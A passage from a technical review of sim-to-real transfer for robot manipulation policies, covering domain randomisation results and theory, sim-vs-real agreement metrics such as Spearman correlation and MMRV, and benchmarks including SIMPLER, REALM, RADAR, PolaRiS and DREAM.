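Reinforcement learning in clean scenes raises success on the real robot by 28 points, nearly as much as randomising all five factors does for imitation (31 points). Combining reinforcement learning with randomisation raises it by 37 points. The gains overlap a lot, since 37 is well below the sum of the separate gains, although the paper describes them as complementary. The comparison is approximate because these policies output actions as discrete tokens, while the imitation policies in the earlier tables output continuous values.

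Reinforcement learning also makes the simulated score a worse guide to real performance. The imitation policy with all factors randomised and the policy that practised in clean scenes score almost the same in simulation, 52.8% and 53.4%, but 37.8% and 33.4% on the robot, which leaves gaps of 15 and 20 points. With reinforcement learning in randomised scenes, the gap grows to 28 points. On the cup task, for example, the policy trained this way succeeds in 87% of simulated rollouts and 51% of real trials. This may be because practice in a simulator also rewards tricks that work only there.

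### Do spatial factors always matter most?

Jin and colleagues conclude that spatial randomisation matters most for transfer to the real robot, and the evidence is good for their set-up. Randomising the table height gave 411 successes in 1,560 real trials, compared with 227 for the background, and each spatial factor did better on average than every appearance factor. The main statistical weakness is that the paper gives only one result for each task and setting. Retraining the same policy with a different random seed could change a score by several points, and running more trials with the original policy wouldn't measure that variation.

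The simulated results alone would be weaker evidence. The simulated tests include shifts in camera position and table height, so a policy trained on these factors has practised part of the test. But so has a policy trained on varied lighting, and the ranking is the same in the real tests, which don't vary camera position or table height.

Extending the conclusion to other robots is riskier because all the policies belong to one model family and use one camera. A wrist camera could show the gap between the fingers and the object as the hand comes down, which might make varied table heights less useful. The wrist camera's position would also become a factor, and Yang and colleagues found in RoboLab that success depends more on it than on the external camera's position.

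The ranking also depends on the range chosen for each factor. Moving the table by 3 cm is not the same amount of randomisation as moving the camera by 1 cm, and neither can be measured on the same scale as a library of textures. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that its ranges received little tuning.

In some studies in simulation, appearance matters far more. *VLK* (2026) trains a humanoid robot to walk using images from its own viewpoint, then tests it with varied lighting and camera conditions. The robot succeeds in 41% of runs when trained without randomisation, 48% with varied cameras, 87% with varied lighting and 90% with both.

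In *ARSTAG*, leaving out background randomisation lowers success from 77.5% to zero, while leaving out geometric randomisation (table size, table position and torso height) lowers it only to 70.0%. The tests include varied backgrounds, so the drop to zero mostly shows how badly the policy copes with a change it has never seen. Geometric randomisation lowered success when it was unnecessary. With the table and torso in their usual positions, a policy trained without it succeeded in 87.5% of rollouts, compared with 72.5% for the fully randomised policy.

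These results are consistent with the real trials. Randomising a factor helps when the test differs from the training scenes in that factor, and a real robot differs from its simulator in several ways at once, including some that nobody has measured.

### When theory predicts transfer

The best-known theoretical account is *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* by Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021). They treat the simulator as a set of M possible worlds that differ in hidden properties such as friction, and assume that the real world is one of them. The simulator draws a world at random for each episode. They define the sim-to-real gap as the reward that the best possible policy would earn in the real world, minus the reward that the trained policy earns there. The tables above use a different gap, the one between simulated and real success rates.

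Their proof starts from a simple argument. Suppose some policy has a gap of at most C in each of the M worlds, so that its gaps add up to at most MC. The policy from randomised training has the best average reward, so its gaps also add up to at most MC. Since no gap can be negative, its gap in any one world, including the real one, is at most MC.

It remains to find a policy with a small C. Chen and colleagues construct one that uses memory. It tries actions whose results differ between worlds, works out which world it is in, and then acts accordingly. A robot could do something similar by nudging an object and watching how far it slides. Over an episode of H steps, the gap then grows no faster than

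D √( M³ H log(MH) ),

up to a constant factor. D limits how many steps it takes on average to get from any state to any other. The worst possible gap is H, so for long episodes the loss per step shrinks towards zero. If the worlds are easy enough to tell apart, the gap grows even more slowly, with a power of log H.

For a continuous range of worlds, the bound also depends on the probability ν that the simulator draws a world close to the real one, and its main term is proportional to 1/ν. Suppose the table height varies evenly over 6 cm and anything within half a centimetre of the real height counts as close. Then ν is 1/6, and doubling the range doubles the main term. With five independent factors of this kind, ν would be 1/7,776. Jin and colleagues nevertheless got their best results on every task by randomising all five factors. This is consistent with the theory, because the gap can be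 smaller than its upper bound.

The guarantee doesn't cover their robot anyway. OpenVLA-OFT has no memory of earlier images, so it can't identify its surroundings by experiment. The theory also assumes that the robot can recover from any mistake, but it can't reach a bottle that has rolled off the table. Chen and colleagues show that without this assumption the gap can grow in proportion to H, the worst possible rate.

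The theory also does not cover frame-wise randomisation. Memory helps a policy only if the hidden property stays the same for long enough to identify it, and later work such as *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) also draws the settings once per episode. Redrawing at every frame makes sense for a background that the policy should ignore, but one draw per episode is better for friction, which the policy might need to estimate and adapt to. Testing that on a robot would require a policy with memory and training scenes with varied friction, and Jin and colleagues' comparison of randomised factors includes neither.

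## Do policies fail in simulation as they fail on real robots?

Jin and colleagues' simulator ranked ten training settings in the same order as the real robot, but it overstated the success rate every time. A simulator that ranks policies correctly can also be wrong about how much a moved camera or a new tablecloth lowers their success rates, so anyone relying on a sweep needs to know whether those drops match the ones on the real robot.

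Pumacay, Singh and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of simulated and real results using *The Colosseum*, a simulated benchmark with 20 tasks and 14 kinds of perturbation. They varied the objects' colour, texture and size, as well as the table, background, lighting, number of distractors, physical properties and camera pose. When they made similar changes on a real robot, the simulated results accounted for about 61% of the variation in the real ones (R² = 0.614). This pooled figure doesn't show which perturbations had similar effects in simulation and on the robot. The simulator was also fairly crude, lacking both high-fidelity visuals and realistic robot control according to *REALM* (Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues, 2025).

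### Matching the simulator to the real scene

*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) addressed both weaknesses with SIMPLER, simulated copies of two real robot set-ups. The policies were trained on real data and never in the simulator.

To match the real robot's control, the researchers replayed its recorded commands in simulation and adjusted the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints until the simulated hand followed the real hand's path. Before this adjustment, the simulated hand missed a drinks can that the real one had picked up.

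"Visual matching" makes the simulated scene look like the real one. A photograph of the real scene, with the robot and loose objects edited out, serves as the backdrop. The simulator renders only the robot and the objects it can touch, with textures copied from photographs. Matching only part of the scene can be worse than matching none of it. In a test with three policies opening and closing drawers, the simulator ranked the policies less accurately with a real backdrop, a matched drawer and an unmatched robot than with no matching. Because the backdrop is a single photograph, the camera has to stay still. Scenes reconstructed in 3D from real sites largely avoid this limit.

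The alternative, "variant aggregation", resembles the randomised tests in the earlier sections. The researchers made two variants each of the background, lighting, distractors and table texture, then averaged success over all of them. Across six policies on the Google robot, the average correlation with real success was 0.778 for variant aggregation and 0.924 for visual matching. Most of the difference came from the drawer tasks, where the correlations were 0.486 and 0.942. The two methods were close for picking up a can (0.960 and 0.976).

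The variants look less like the real scene, so policies that are sensitive to appearance do worse in them. One such policy, Octo-Base, picked up the can in 29.3% of real trials, 17.0% of rollouts with visual matching and 0.6% with variant aggregation. Averages over random scenes can still be useful. The real trials took place in one setting, which visual matching copies, and checking an average over many rooms would require real trials in many rooms.

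### Measuring agreement

The can task is a good example for comparing measures of agreement. The table gives success rates in per cent. The three RT-1 rows show the same policy at different stages of training.

| Policy | Real robot | Visual matching |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RT-1, 15% of training | 92.0 | 71.0 |
| RT-2-X | 90.7 | 78.7 |
| RT-1, fully trained | 85.3 | 85.7 |
| RT-1-X | 76.0 | 56.7 |
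| Octo-Base | 29.3 | 17.0 |
| RT-1, start of training | 13.3 | 2.7 |

Pearson correlation measures how closely the points lie to a straight line. If policy i has real success xᵢ and simulated success yᵢ, with averages x̄ and ȳ, it is

r = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √( Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)² ).

For the can task, the correlation (r) between simulated and real success rates is 0.98. A simulator that halved every real success rate would still have an r of 1, so a high r doesn't mean that the simulated rates are close to the real ones.

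Spearman correlation is the same calculation applied to ranks. If dᵢ is the difference between a policy's real and simulated ranks among n policies, and there are no ties, it simplifies to

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / ( n(n² − 1) ).

In the table, two versions of RT-1 swap first and third place. The squared rank differences add up to 8, so ρ = 1 − 48/210, or 0.77.

This measure penalises a swap between two nearly equal policies as much as one between a good policy and a bad one. Li and colleagues therefore proposed the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). For each policy, it takes the largest real gap to any policy that the simulator puts on the wrong side of it, then averages these gaps:

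MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ | xᵢ − xⱼ |, counting only policies j in the wrong order relative to i.

The largest such gap is 6.7 points for each of the two swapped RT-1 versions and 5.4 points for RT-2-X. The other three policies have no violation, so they count as zero. The average over all six is 3.1 points, or 0.031, and a perfect score is zero.

The Pearson correlation of 0.98 depends heavily on the two weakest policies. Without them, it falls to 0.62, and the Spearman correlation falls to 0.2. Simulation results clearly separate good policies from bad ones here, but developers more often have to choose between several good ones.

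### Five policies in three simulated benchmarks

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (June 2026) reports a harder test. It compares three simulated benchmarks, SIMPLER, REALM and VLA-Arena (2025), with a real DROID arm, using five recent VLAs: π0, π0-FAST, π0.5, GR00T N1.6 and GR00T N1.7.

The researchers matched nine simulated tabletop tasks to real ones with the same skill and success condition. The tasks include picking and placing, rotating objects, and opening and closing. They then made four kinds of change:

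- vision: blur, contrast and lighting
- layout: the positions of objects
- language: the wording of the instruction
- behaviour: an unfamiliar object to handle.

Each combination of policy, task and change got 20 simulated rollouts and 5 real ones, for totals of 11,800 and 1,115. The upper rows of the table give the Spearman correlation between the simulated and real rankings of the five policies.

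| Change | VLA-Arena | SIMPLER | REALM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vision | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Layout | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Language | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Behaviour | 0.5 | not tested | 0.7 |
| Average Spearman | 0.575 | 0.400 | 0.700 |
| Average Pearson | 0.725 | 0.402 | 0.785 |
| Average MMRV | 0.060 | 0.128 | 0.030 |

REALM has the best average on all three measures, but five policies are very few for comparing rankings. Of the 120 ways to order them, 14 give a correlation of at least 0.7 with the real order, so a random ordering would reach 0.7 about one time in nine. REALM's four tests are also far from independent, because it ranks the policies identically under three of the changes and almost identically under layout. An average of 0.7 across them is therefore much easier to explain by luck than the same average across four independent tests.

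Using the same policy ranking for all four changes would have given an average correlation of 0.825, higher than any of the three benchmarks achieved. That ranking is the one REALM gives for layout: π0.5, GR00T N1.7, π0, π0-FAST, then GR00T N1.6. I picked it with hindsight, but the result shows that most of the agreement is about which policies are better in general. A simulator can therefore score well on this measure without capturing how a particular change affects a particular policy.

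The ranking of the benchmarks also depends on which changes are included. VLA-Arena ranks the policies perfectly under language changes but no better than chance under vision changes. Without vision changes, its average is 0.77, slightly ahead of REALM's 0.73.

Some of the policies also had very similar success rates on the real robot. Under layout changes, REALM ranks only one pair in the wrong order, π0 and GR00T N1.7. If the real gap between them is g, two of the five policies have a violation of g, so MMRV is 2g/5. The reported MMRV is 0.008, which makes g 2 percentage points. Each real success rate comes from 45 rollouts, five on each of nine tasks, so 2 points is about one rollout. A similar calculation puts four of the five policies within about 8 points of each other when the object is unfamiliar. At success rates near 50%, the margin of error on such a gap is roughly 20 points, so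 repeating the real trials could easily change the ranking that the simulators are supposed to reproduce.

SIMPLER's low score doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier result. The six policies originally tested in SIMPLER ranged from almost untrained to very good, which made them easier to rank. SIMPLER was also built around two other robots and supports only one camera view. The study had to leave two rotation tasks out of its SIMPLER tests.

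The researchers conclude that the fidelity of the simulator matters more than small mismatches between tasks. To test this, they replaced the banana in one REALM task with corn, a courgette, a hot dog, a carrot or a cucumber. The success rates changed, but the policies still ranked in the same order. This result makes mismatched objects a less likely explanation, at least for that task. It doesn't establish fidelity as the cause, because the benchmarks also differ in their physics engines and in the unfamiliar objects they use.

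### The right order at the wrong level

In RoboLab, Yang and colleagues compared four policies and found a Spearman correlation of 1.00 between simulated and real performance, but a Pearson correlation of only 0.68. The simulator ranked the policies correctly, which a random ordering would do once in 24 attempts, but π0 did far better on the real robot than in simulation. The simulated results would therefore have identified the best of the four policies, but would have misled someone deciding whether π0 was good enough to deploy.

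Kim and colleagues report a correlation of 0.96 on picking for MolmoSpaces. This is strong evidence for that task, but it doesn't cover the benchmark's drawer, door or navigation tasks. The correlation also depends on how much the policies differ, as does the 0.98 for SIMPLER's can task.

X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) compares tasks instead of policies. The company trained one policy, Wall-OSS-0.5, only on real data and ran it on eight real tasks and simulated copies of them. Across the tasks, real and simulated results had a correlation of 0.74 for success rates and 0.84 for partial-credit scores. The abstract gives only the higher figure. Both figures measure whether tasks that are hard on the real robot are also hard in simulation, so they don't show that the benchmark would rank several policies correctly.

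For the five easier tasks, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.96. On the other three, which require precision, the policy did much worse in simulation. It put a pair of glasses on a shelf in 70% of real trials and in none of the simulated ones. When an attempt failed in simulation, the legs of the glasses could fold, leaving the policy in a situation it had not been trained on.

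A policy can behave differently in simulation and on a real robot even when its success rates are similar. The policy put a spoon in a bowl in 100% of real trials and 80% of simulated rollouts. In the examples that the report illustrates, it picked up the spoon on the first try in the real trial but took ten tries in the simulated one. X Square Robot saw repeated attempts in nearly every simulated rollout, so a stricter time limit would have lowered the simulated score much more than the real one.

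### Does each change do the same damage?

The June 2026 study also measures how severely each change affects a policy relative to the others. If S is a policy's success rate under one change, and S_max and S_min are its highest and lowest rates across all the changes tested, the normalised sensitivity is

I = ( S_max − S ) / ( S_max − S_min ).

Suppose a policy succeeds in 60% of rollouts with vision changes, 40% with layout changes, 55% with reworded instructions and 30% with unfamiliar objects. The sensitivity to each change is the gap between its success rate and the highest rate, divided by the 30-point range. The sensitivities are therefore 0, 20/30 = 0.67, 5/30 = 0.17 and 1.

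The formula removes the overall loss. A policy with success rates of 90.6, 90.4, 90.55 and 90.3% has the same sensitivities, although none of the changes noticeably harms it. The formula doesn't include success in the nominal condition, so a change that halves a policy's success rate can have a sensitivity of zero, as long as the other changes are worse.

The table gives the averages over the five policies.

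| Change | Real robot | REALM | VLA-Arena | SIMPLER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vision | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| Layout | 0.68 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Language | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.34 |
| Behaviour | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 | not tested |

REALM is the only benchmark that ranks the four changes by damage in the same order as the real-robot tests. An unfamiliar object was the most damaging change for every policy, both in REALM and in reality. Layout was the most damaging change in VLA-Arena, so a developer who relied on VLA-Arena would probably work on the wrong weakness.

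Across all the policies and changes, REALM's sensitivities have a Pearson correlation of 0.875 with the real ones, but this overstates the agreement because every policy has one value of exactly 0 and one of exactly 1 by construction. If a simulator identified the mildest and harshest change for each policy and filled in the two values between them at random, the correlation would still be around 0.75 to 0.8.

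The researchers recommend designing perturbations so that their relative severity matches the real world. Their evidence is that benchmarks that better reproduce the policies' sensitivities also tend to rank the policies more accurately. The recommendation is sensible, but they compared only three benchmarks.

The values also depend on which changes the test includes. SIMPLER has no unfamiliar objects, so its column uses a different scale from the others. Adding a very damaging change, such as a large camera movement, would shrink all the other values although their success rates would stay the same.

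### Fine-tuning in the simulator

A policy trained on real images may do badly in a simulator just because the scene looks unfamiliar. To reduce this effect, the researchers fine-tuned the policies on a few demonstrations collected in REALM and repeated the simulated tests.

| Measure of agreement with the real robot | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spearman correlation of policy rankings | 0.700 | 0.875 |
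| MMRV | 0.030 | 0.015 |
| Pearson correlation of sensitivities | 0.875 | 0.970 |
| Average error in sensitivity | 0.110 | 0.041 |

Better performance alone doesn't explain the improvement, since the π policies, for instance, did worse at stacking a cube after fine-tuning. The sensitivities are the more convincing part of the result because the average error fell by more than half, while the new ranking correlation is only slightly above the fixed list's 0.825.

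Fine-tuning on five demonstrations per task improved several measures, and ten gave the best agreement with the real robot. With twenty, the ranking stayed reasonably good, but the sensitivities matched the real robot's less well than before any fine-tuning. The researchers think the policies overfitted to the simulated tasks and became less sensitive to changes such as reworded instructions. LIBERO-trained policies may show an extreme form of this, since they learned entirely in the scenes later used to test them.

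The researchers could identify ten as the best number of demonstrations only because they had real results to compare with. A team using a simulator to avoid real trials would have to guess the number, or run real trials on a few policies and hope that the same number suits the rest.

### Moving a real camera

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* lists vision changes to blur, contrast and light, but none that moves a camera. Blur, contrast and light are also the mildest of the 15 perturbations in REALM's simulated tests. The finding that vision changes do the least damage therefore applies only to these changes.

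REALM includes random shifts of the external camera. Sedlacek and colleagues tested three policies in simulation and ranked the perturbations by how much they changed a policy's progress through a task. The camera shift came eighth, and lighting and blur came last. Moving the camera improved progress in some cases.

This ranking ignores the direction of each change, so random variation also raises the scores. Each average comes from 25 rollouts. If progress, which runs from 0 to 1, has a standard deviation of 0.35 between rollouts, two averages will typically differ by about 0.10 even when the perturbation has no effect. The purely visual perturbations all scored at least 0.12, so the mildest of them are hard to distinguish from chance.

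REALM compares nearly 800 pairs of real and simulated rollouts across three policies, seven tasks and five perturbations. Sedlacek and colleagues report strong correlations between real and simulated progress, both overall and for each perturbation. But the running text describes the perturbations only as visual and behavioural, so it doesn't establish that anyone moved the real camera. From that text alone, REALM's validation can't be counted as evidence about camera position.

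SIMPLER provides more direct evidence. Li and colleagues varied five factors in simulation and compared the effects with the real-robot results of Xie and colleagues described earlier. The table gives the change in success rate, in percentage points, for a version of RT-1 trained without image augmentation. The simulated figures are averages over two tasks, picking up a can and moving one object near another.

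| Change | Simulation | Real robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Background | +4 | −3 |
| Lighting | +6 | −8 |
| Table texture | −10 | −39 |
| Camera pose | −47 | −46 |

The camera results agree closely between simulation and the real robot, including for a second version of RT-1 trained with augmented images, which lost 39 points in simulation and about 38 on the real robot. This agreement is probably partly luck, because the simulated average includes a loss of 75 points on the can task and 19 on the other. The camera's direction also matters. On the can task, the first version succeeded in 5% of rollouts when the camera pointed lower and 28% when it pointed higher.

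Simulated and real results agree much less for the other factors. Simulation understates the effect of a new table texture by almost 30 points. New lighting and backgrounds raise success in simulation but lower it on the real robot. The published comparison uses the absolute values of these changes, so a gain of 6 points and a loss of 8 look similar. The table leaves out distractors because Li and colleagues removed them on the second task instead of adding them. There were few real trials, so small differences could be due to chance, but the gap for table texture is hard to explain that way.

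Simulation also revealed a weakness in Octo-Base before anyone had tested for it on the real robot. Its success rate with the can varied from 0 to 29% depending on the colours of the simulated arm, while RT-1-X's stayed between 51 and 65%. When the researchers then wrapped the real arm in gift paper, Octo-Base's success rate fell from 29% to zero. RT-1-X's fell by almost as many points, from 76 to 52%.

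The camera evidence comes from two versions of one policy on a robot with a head-mounted camera. It doesn't cover displacement of the wrist camera, which hurt performance most in RoboLab. Testing that would require shifting a real robot's wrist camera by measured amounts and repeating the same shifts in simulation.

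## What real deployments add that randomised scenes leave out

A trial on a real robot includes cable drag, uneven friction and network delays, even if nobody thought of them beforehand. In *RADAR*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026) test policies on a real arm designed to work without supervision. A motorised platform resets the objects between attempts, and cameras measure the result in 3D. The score is the intersection over union (IoU), which is the volume shared by the object's final and intended bounding boxes, divided by the volume they cover together. A 5 cm cube that lands 1 cm to one side of its target scores 0.67, and one that lands entirely outside it scores zero.

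The researchers fine-tuned five policies on demonstrations from their own robot and tested each in 32 trials with blocks. π0.5 succeeded 17 times, π0 and π0-FAST succeeded twice each, and OpenVLA and RDT, another large policy, never succeeded. The researchers then changed one condition at a time. The results of these later tests appear to be for π0.5, since the unperturbed scores match its first result.

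| Change | Successes in 32 trials | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 17 | 36–69% |
| Robot's starting position | 12 | 23–55% |
| Reworded instruction | 5 | 7–32% |
| Lighting | 4 | 5–28% |
| Sensor noise | 4 | 5–28% |
| Overexposed images | 2 | 2–20% |
| Underexposed images | 2 | 2–20% |
| Background | 0 | 0–11% |

Every change except the new starting position lowered success by more than chance would plausibly explain. There are too few trials to rank the other six changes, but the pattern is very different from LIBERO-Plus, where new backgrounds did the least damage on average and a new starting position did nearly the most. Different definitions may explain part of this. RADAR's background changes can include the tabletop and distracting objects, and Xie and colleagues found that a new table texture did far more harm than a new backdrop.

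Tests on a real robot can still use artificial disturbances. RADAR's sensor noise is synthetic, and its design describes noise in depth maps and small errors in the camera extrinsics. π0.5 normally uses neither depth maps nor extrinsics, so the noise that cut its successes to 4 was probably added to the colour images. The abstract reports this result as a fall in average IoU from 0.261 to 0.068. That average weights four groups of tasks equally, so a trial with one block counts two and a half times as much as a trial with two or three.

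Chen and colleagues also saw policies reach for the nearest or most conspicuous block instead of the one in the colour the instruction named. But rewording the instruction reduced successes from 17 to 5, so, as with LIBERO-Plus, describing the policies as insensitive to language is too strong.

RoboArena runs real-robot trials across several sites instead of repeating a fixed set of tasks in one cell. It uses robots built to the DROID specification, gives partial credit for progress through a task, and ranks the policies on a leaderboard. *POLARIS* reports that RoboArena's tasks include soft objects and complex contact. An average over such varied trials is closer to everyday use than RADAR's block tasks, but it can't show whether the light or an awkward object caused a failure. RoboArena and RADAR are both research tests, so neither measures how often a robot in daily service fails.

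### Factors without a setting

A simulator has settings for the factors its developers thought of. Call these ξ, as before, and let u stand for everything else, such as the softness of a cloth or the wear on a gripper pad. The simulator keeps u at some value u₀, so a randomised test estimates

E[ S(ξ, u₀) ], with ξ drawn from p(ξ).

In deployment, the factors u that the simulator holds fixed at u₀ also vary. Widening p(ξ), the distribution of randomised factors, doesn't change u₀, so if every simulated object is rigid, even a test with a million camera positions can't show how a policy handles cloth. In training, randomising one factor can sometimes prepare a policy for variation in another. Jin and colleagues' robot benefited from training with varied table heights although the real table never moved, probably because the variation covered calibration errors. This only works when the two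 factors have similar effects.

Contact is a weak point even with rigid objects, as the hammer task showed, and soft objects are harder still. Jain and colleagues' system, PolaRiS, tests policies in simulated copies of real scenes, and one of its tasks tells the robot to scrub a frying pan with a sponge. Under the scoring rules in the preprint (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *PolaRiS*), the robot gets full marks once the sponge is in the pan, whether or not it has scrubbed.

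Randomised scenes also leave out wear. Jain and colleagues list the absence of wear as an advantage of simulation. It helps make comparisons between policies fair, but it removes a condition that every working robot eventually faces. They did vary the controller settings by 10% in either direction, and friction and mass by 20%. All the policies did worse, although their scores still correlated with real performance at 0.76 or higher.

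These ranges are centred on the measured robot's values, but wear usually shifts those values in one direction. A range of 20% either way excludes a pad that has lost 40% of its friction. Under the grip formula from the section on the 10,000 real trials, that pad needs 67% more force to hold the same object.

The effect of a small hardware error also depends on whether the policy commands velocities or positions. If it commands velocities and a joint at the base turns 0.5° per second too fast, the joint is 10° off after 20 seconds without correction, and a hand half a metre away is 8.7 cm from where it should be. New images let a policy correct some of this drift. If the policy commands positions, a constant error of 0.5° moves the hand by only 0.4 cm. Jain and colleagues tested only policies that command positions, partly because these are easier to simulate accurately, so their results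 are weaker evidence about robots that take velocity commands.

Delay matters less in a static scene. RADAR includes network, policy and hardware time in each trial, but its published procedure completes each action before taking the next image, so if the blocks stay still, a slow policy mostly just takes longer. Its main results tables don't compare different delays.

Delay does matter when something moves, as the earlier example of late images showed. The wait between images adds to that delay. In RADAR, π0.5 performs ten actions between images, which would take 0.67 seconds at a DROID robot's 15 commands per second. A person's hand moving at half a metre per second would travel 33 cm in that time. So a policy that places a stationary block perfectly could still be unsafe beside a person.

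Most of the tests in the earlier sections also fix the scene settings at the start of each rollout. RobustVLA is an exception, since it changes the light every few steps and pushes the arm. How much this matters depends on the length of the job. If changes occur at random at a rate of λ per minute, the chance of at least one during a job of T minutes is

1 − e^(−λT).

If someone moves an object on the table every ten minutes on average, a two-minute job has an 18% chance of being interrupted, compared with 3% for a 20-second grasp. Leaving such changes out of a test made of short tasks would therefore change its results very little.

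Simulated scores can also fail to show how well a policy handles unfamiliar tasks. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned their policies on LIBERO's tasks and then tested them on the same tasks. Nearly all scored between 90 and 95%, although the same policies ranged from poor to good on real robots. Fine-tuning on the test tasks had evidently removed most of the differences between their simulated scores. Randomising the lighting in those scenes might separate the policies again, but it would not show which of them can do a task they have never been trained on.

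### What evening does to a camera

Even when a simulator has a setting for every relevant factor, drawing the settings independently can give the wrong mixture of scenes. A table by a window might get 2,000 lux in the afternoon and 50 lux from a lamp in the evening. The camera responds to this fortyfold drop by lengthening the exposure, say from 5 to 20 milliseconds, and raising the gain to make up the rest. For a readout error of 3 and a hand moving at half a metre per second, the formulas from the section on sensor noise give the following changes in the images.

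| | Afternoon | Evening |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Photons collected by a typical pixel | 1,000 | 100 |
| Noise relative to the signal | 3% | 10% |
| Smear seen by an external camera 1 m away | 1.5 pixels | 6 pixels |
| Smear seen by a wrist camera 20 cm away | 7.5 pixels | 30 pixels |

Sunset therefore brings darkness, noise and blur at the same time. Suppose the robot works ten hours a day, two of them after dark. All three conditions then occur together 20% of the time. A simulator that gives each one the correct 20% probability but draws them independently combines them in only

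0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%

of rollouts, which is 25 times too rarely.

Suppose a policy succeeds in 90% of rollouts with any one or two of these conditions but only 30% with all three. It averages 89.5% in the randomised test but 78% in use, where the three conditions occur together more often. Checking each factor's range wouldn't reveal the error, because each factor has the right distribution on its own.

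Independent sampling also produces conditions that rarely occur. In this example, 16% of rollouts combine evening noise with afternoon light. Reweighting the results could correct the average, but in a test of 1,000 rollouts, the estimate for the evening would be based entirely on about eight rollouts.

A better method is to sample the cause and calculate its effects. For example, the simulator can sample a time of day, calculate the light on the table, and use that to set the exposure, gain, noise and blur. This requires some knowledge of the site and the camera, but fewer arbitrary ranges than sampling each effect separately.

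RADAR's design includes a "chaos" test that combines dim light, an unusual starting position, a reworded instruction and a slightly miscalibrated camera. As described, the test draws from each factor's distribution, so it would expose failures caused by combined changes, but not necessarily as often as they would occur in real deployments. The main results tables don't include this test, but they show that π0.5 rarely succeeded with changed lighting, underexposure or sensor noise, each tested alone.

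### Copying the site instead of guessing its range

The main way to deal with missing and wrongly combined factors is to model the place where the robot will work. PolaRiS builds this model from a two-to-five-minute video. Software works out where the camera was in each frame, and a printed board in the scene gives the scale. PolaRiS then represents the scene with Gaussian splatting, which fits many small, coloured, partly transparent discs until their rendered image matches the video. It also extracts a solid surface from the discs so that a physics engine can calculate contact.

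The robot needs its own scan. PolaRiS attaches each of its discs to a link of the arm, and if the joint angles are q, a disc at position μ moves to

μ′ = R(q)μ + t(q),

where R and t are the rotation and displacement of that link. Another network makes 3D models of the loose objects from photographs. Creating a new scene takes less than 20 minutes of human work and usually under an hour in total. Since everything is in 3D, the simulator can render a moving wrist camera, which SIMPLER's photographic backdrops don't allow.

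The copies were not accurate enough to rank the policies without fine-tuning the policies first. Jain and colleagues therefore collected about 350 simulated demonstrations in 15 other scenes and briefly fine-tuned the policies on a mix of 10% simulated and 90% original training data. They then compared the fine-tuned policies in simulation with the original policies on real robots.

The real tests covered five policies in six scenes, with 20 rollouts for each combination, or 600 in total. Real and simulated performance had an average correlation of 0.83. The paper reports more than 93,000 simulated rollouts, but the main comparison accounts for only 1,500, 50 for each policy and scene. Most of the rest probably come from the LIBERO comparison and from experiments on PolaRiS itself.

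PolaRiS scores also had a correlation of 0.98 with RoboArena's, but the comparison covered only four policies. If the two sets of scores were unrelated and normally distributed, every correlation from −1 to 1 would be equally likely with four policies, so 0.98 or higher would occur about once in 100 times. The agreement is unlikely to be luck, but four policies are too few to show how strong it is. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that absolute success rates still match poorly and that PolaRiS doesn't replace real tests.

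The preprint attributes most of the remaining error to the images. With π0-FAST, replacing the real images with simulated ones lowered performance by about 25% across three tasks, while replacing the real arm's movement with simulated movement did not lower it. But some of the 25% loss could come from simulated contact, because success in the image test depended on simulated objects. In the movement test, a real arm followed the simulated joint positions and touched real objects, so that test didn't measure the effect of simulated contact.

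The fine-tuning also complicates a sweep. The simulated tests measure a modified policy, and training on simulated images could make it more tolerant of a moved camera than the policy on the real robot. Jain and colleagues show that the copies preserve the ranking of policies in unchanged scenes, but checking a camera sweep would require moving the real and simulated cameras by the same amounts and comparing the losses in performance.

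*SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues at NVIDIA and elsewhere) builds a simulated scene automatically from one video. The project page reports an average correlation of 0.911 between simulated and real results, higher than PolaRiS in the team's own comparison. It also shows a policy that succeeds in 28% of simulated rollouts and 16% of real ones, so success rates can again match poorly despite a high correlation. SimFoundry can generate variants of the scanned objects, scenes and tasks too, which seems a sensible compromise because it randomises around a real place.

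### DREAM: training for one workspace

A scan can supply training data as well as tests. *DREAM* (Sato, Matsushima and colleagues, 2026) starts from a short video and a written instruction, such as to put a blue block in a red bowl. A language model translates the instruction into goals for a planning program, which produces 50 successful demonstrations. The system then adapts these to new object positions and renders the images.

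DREAM assumes that the workspace is static, the objects are rigid and the positions of both cameras are known. It also keeps less of the scan than PolaRiS does, because its physics engine contains only the robot, the movable objects and a ground plane. The rest of the room exists only as an image, so tests can't reveal collisions with the surroundings, and a simulated arm could pass through a shelf that would stop the real one.

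To check the simulated copy, Sato and colleagues ran three policies in it and on the real robot. Simulated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.98 on the block task and 0.99 on a task of putting a banana and a peach on a plate. Simulated success was mostly 7 to 14 percentage points lower, a difference of only one or two trials out of the 15 run per policy and task. Three policies are also very few, since a random ordering would be correct one time in six.

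The same small numbers limit the training results.

| Policy and task | 100 human demonstrations | 1,000 DREAM demonstrations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| π0.5, block | 13 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| π0.5, fruit | 12 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| SmolVLA, block | 11 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| SmolVLA, fruit | 4 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

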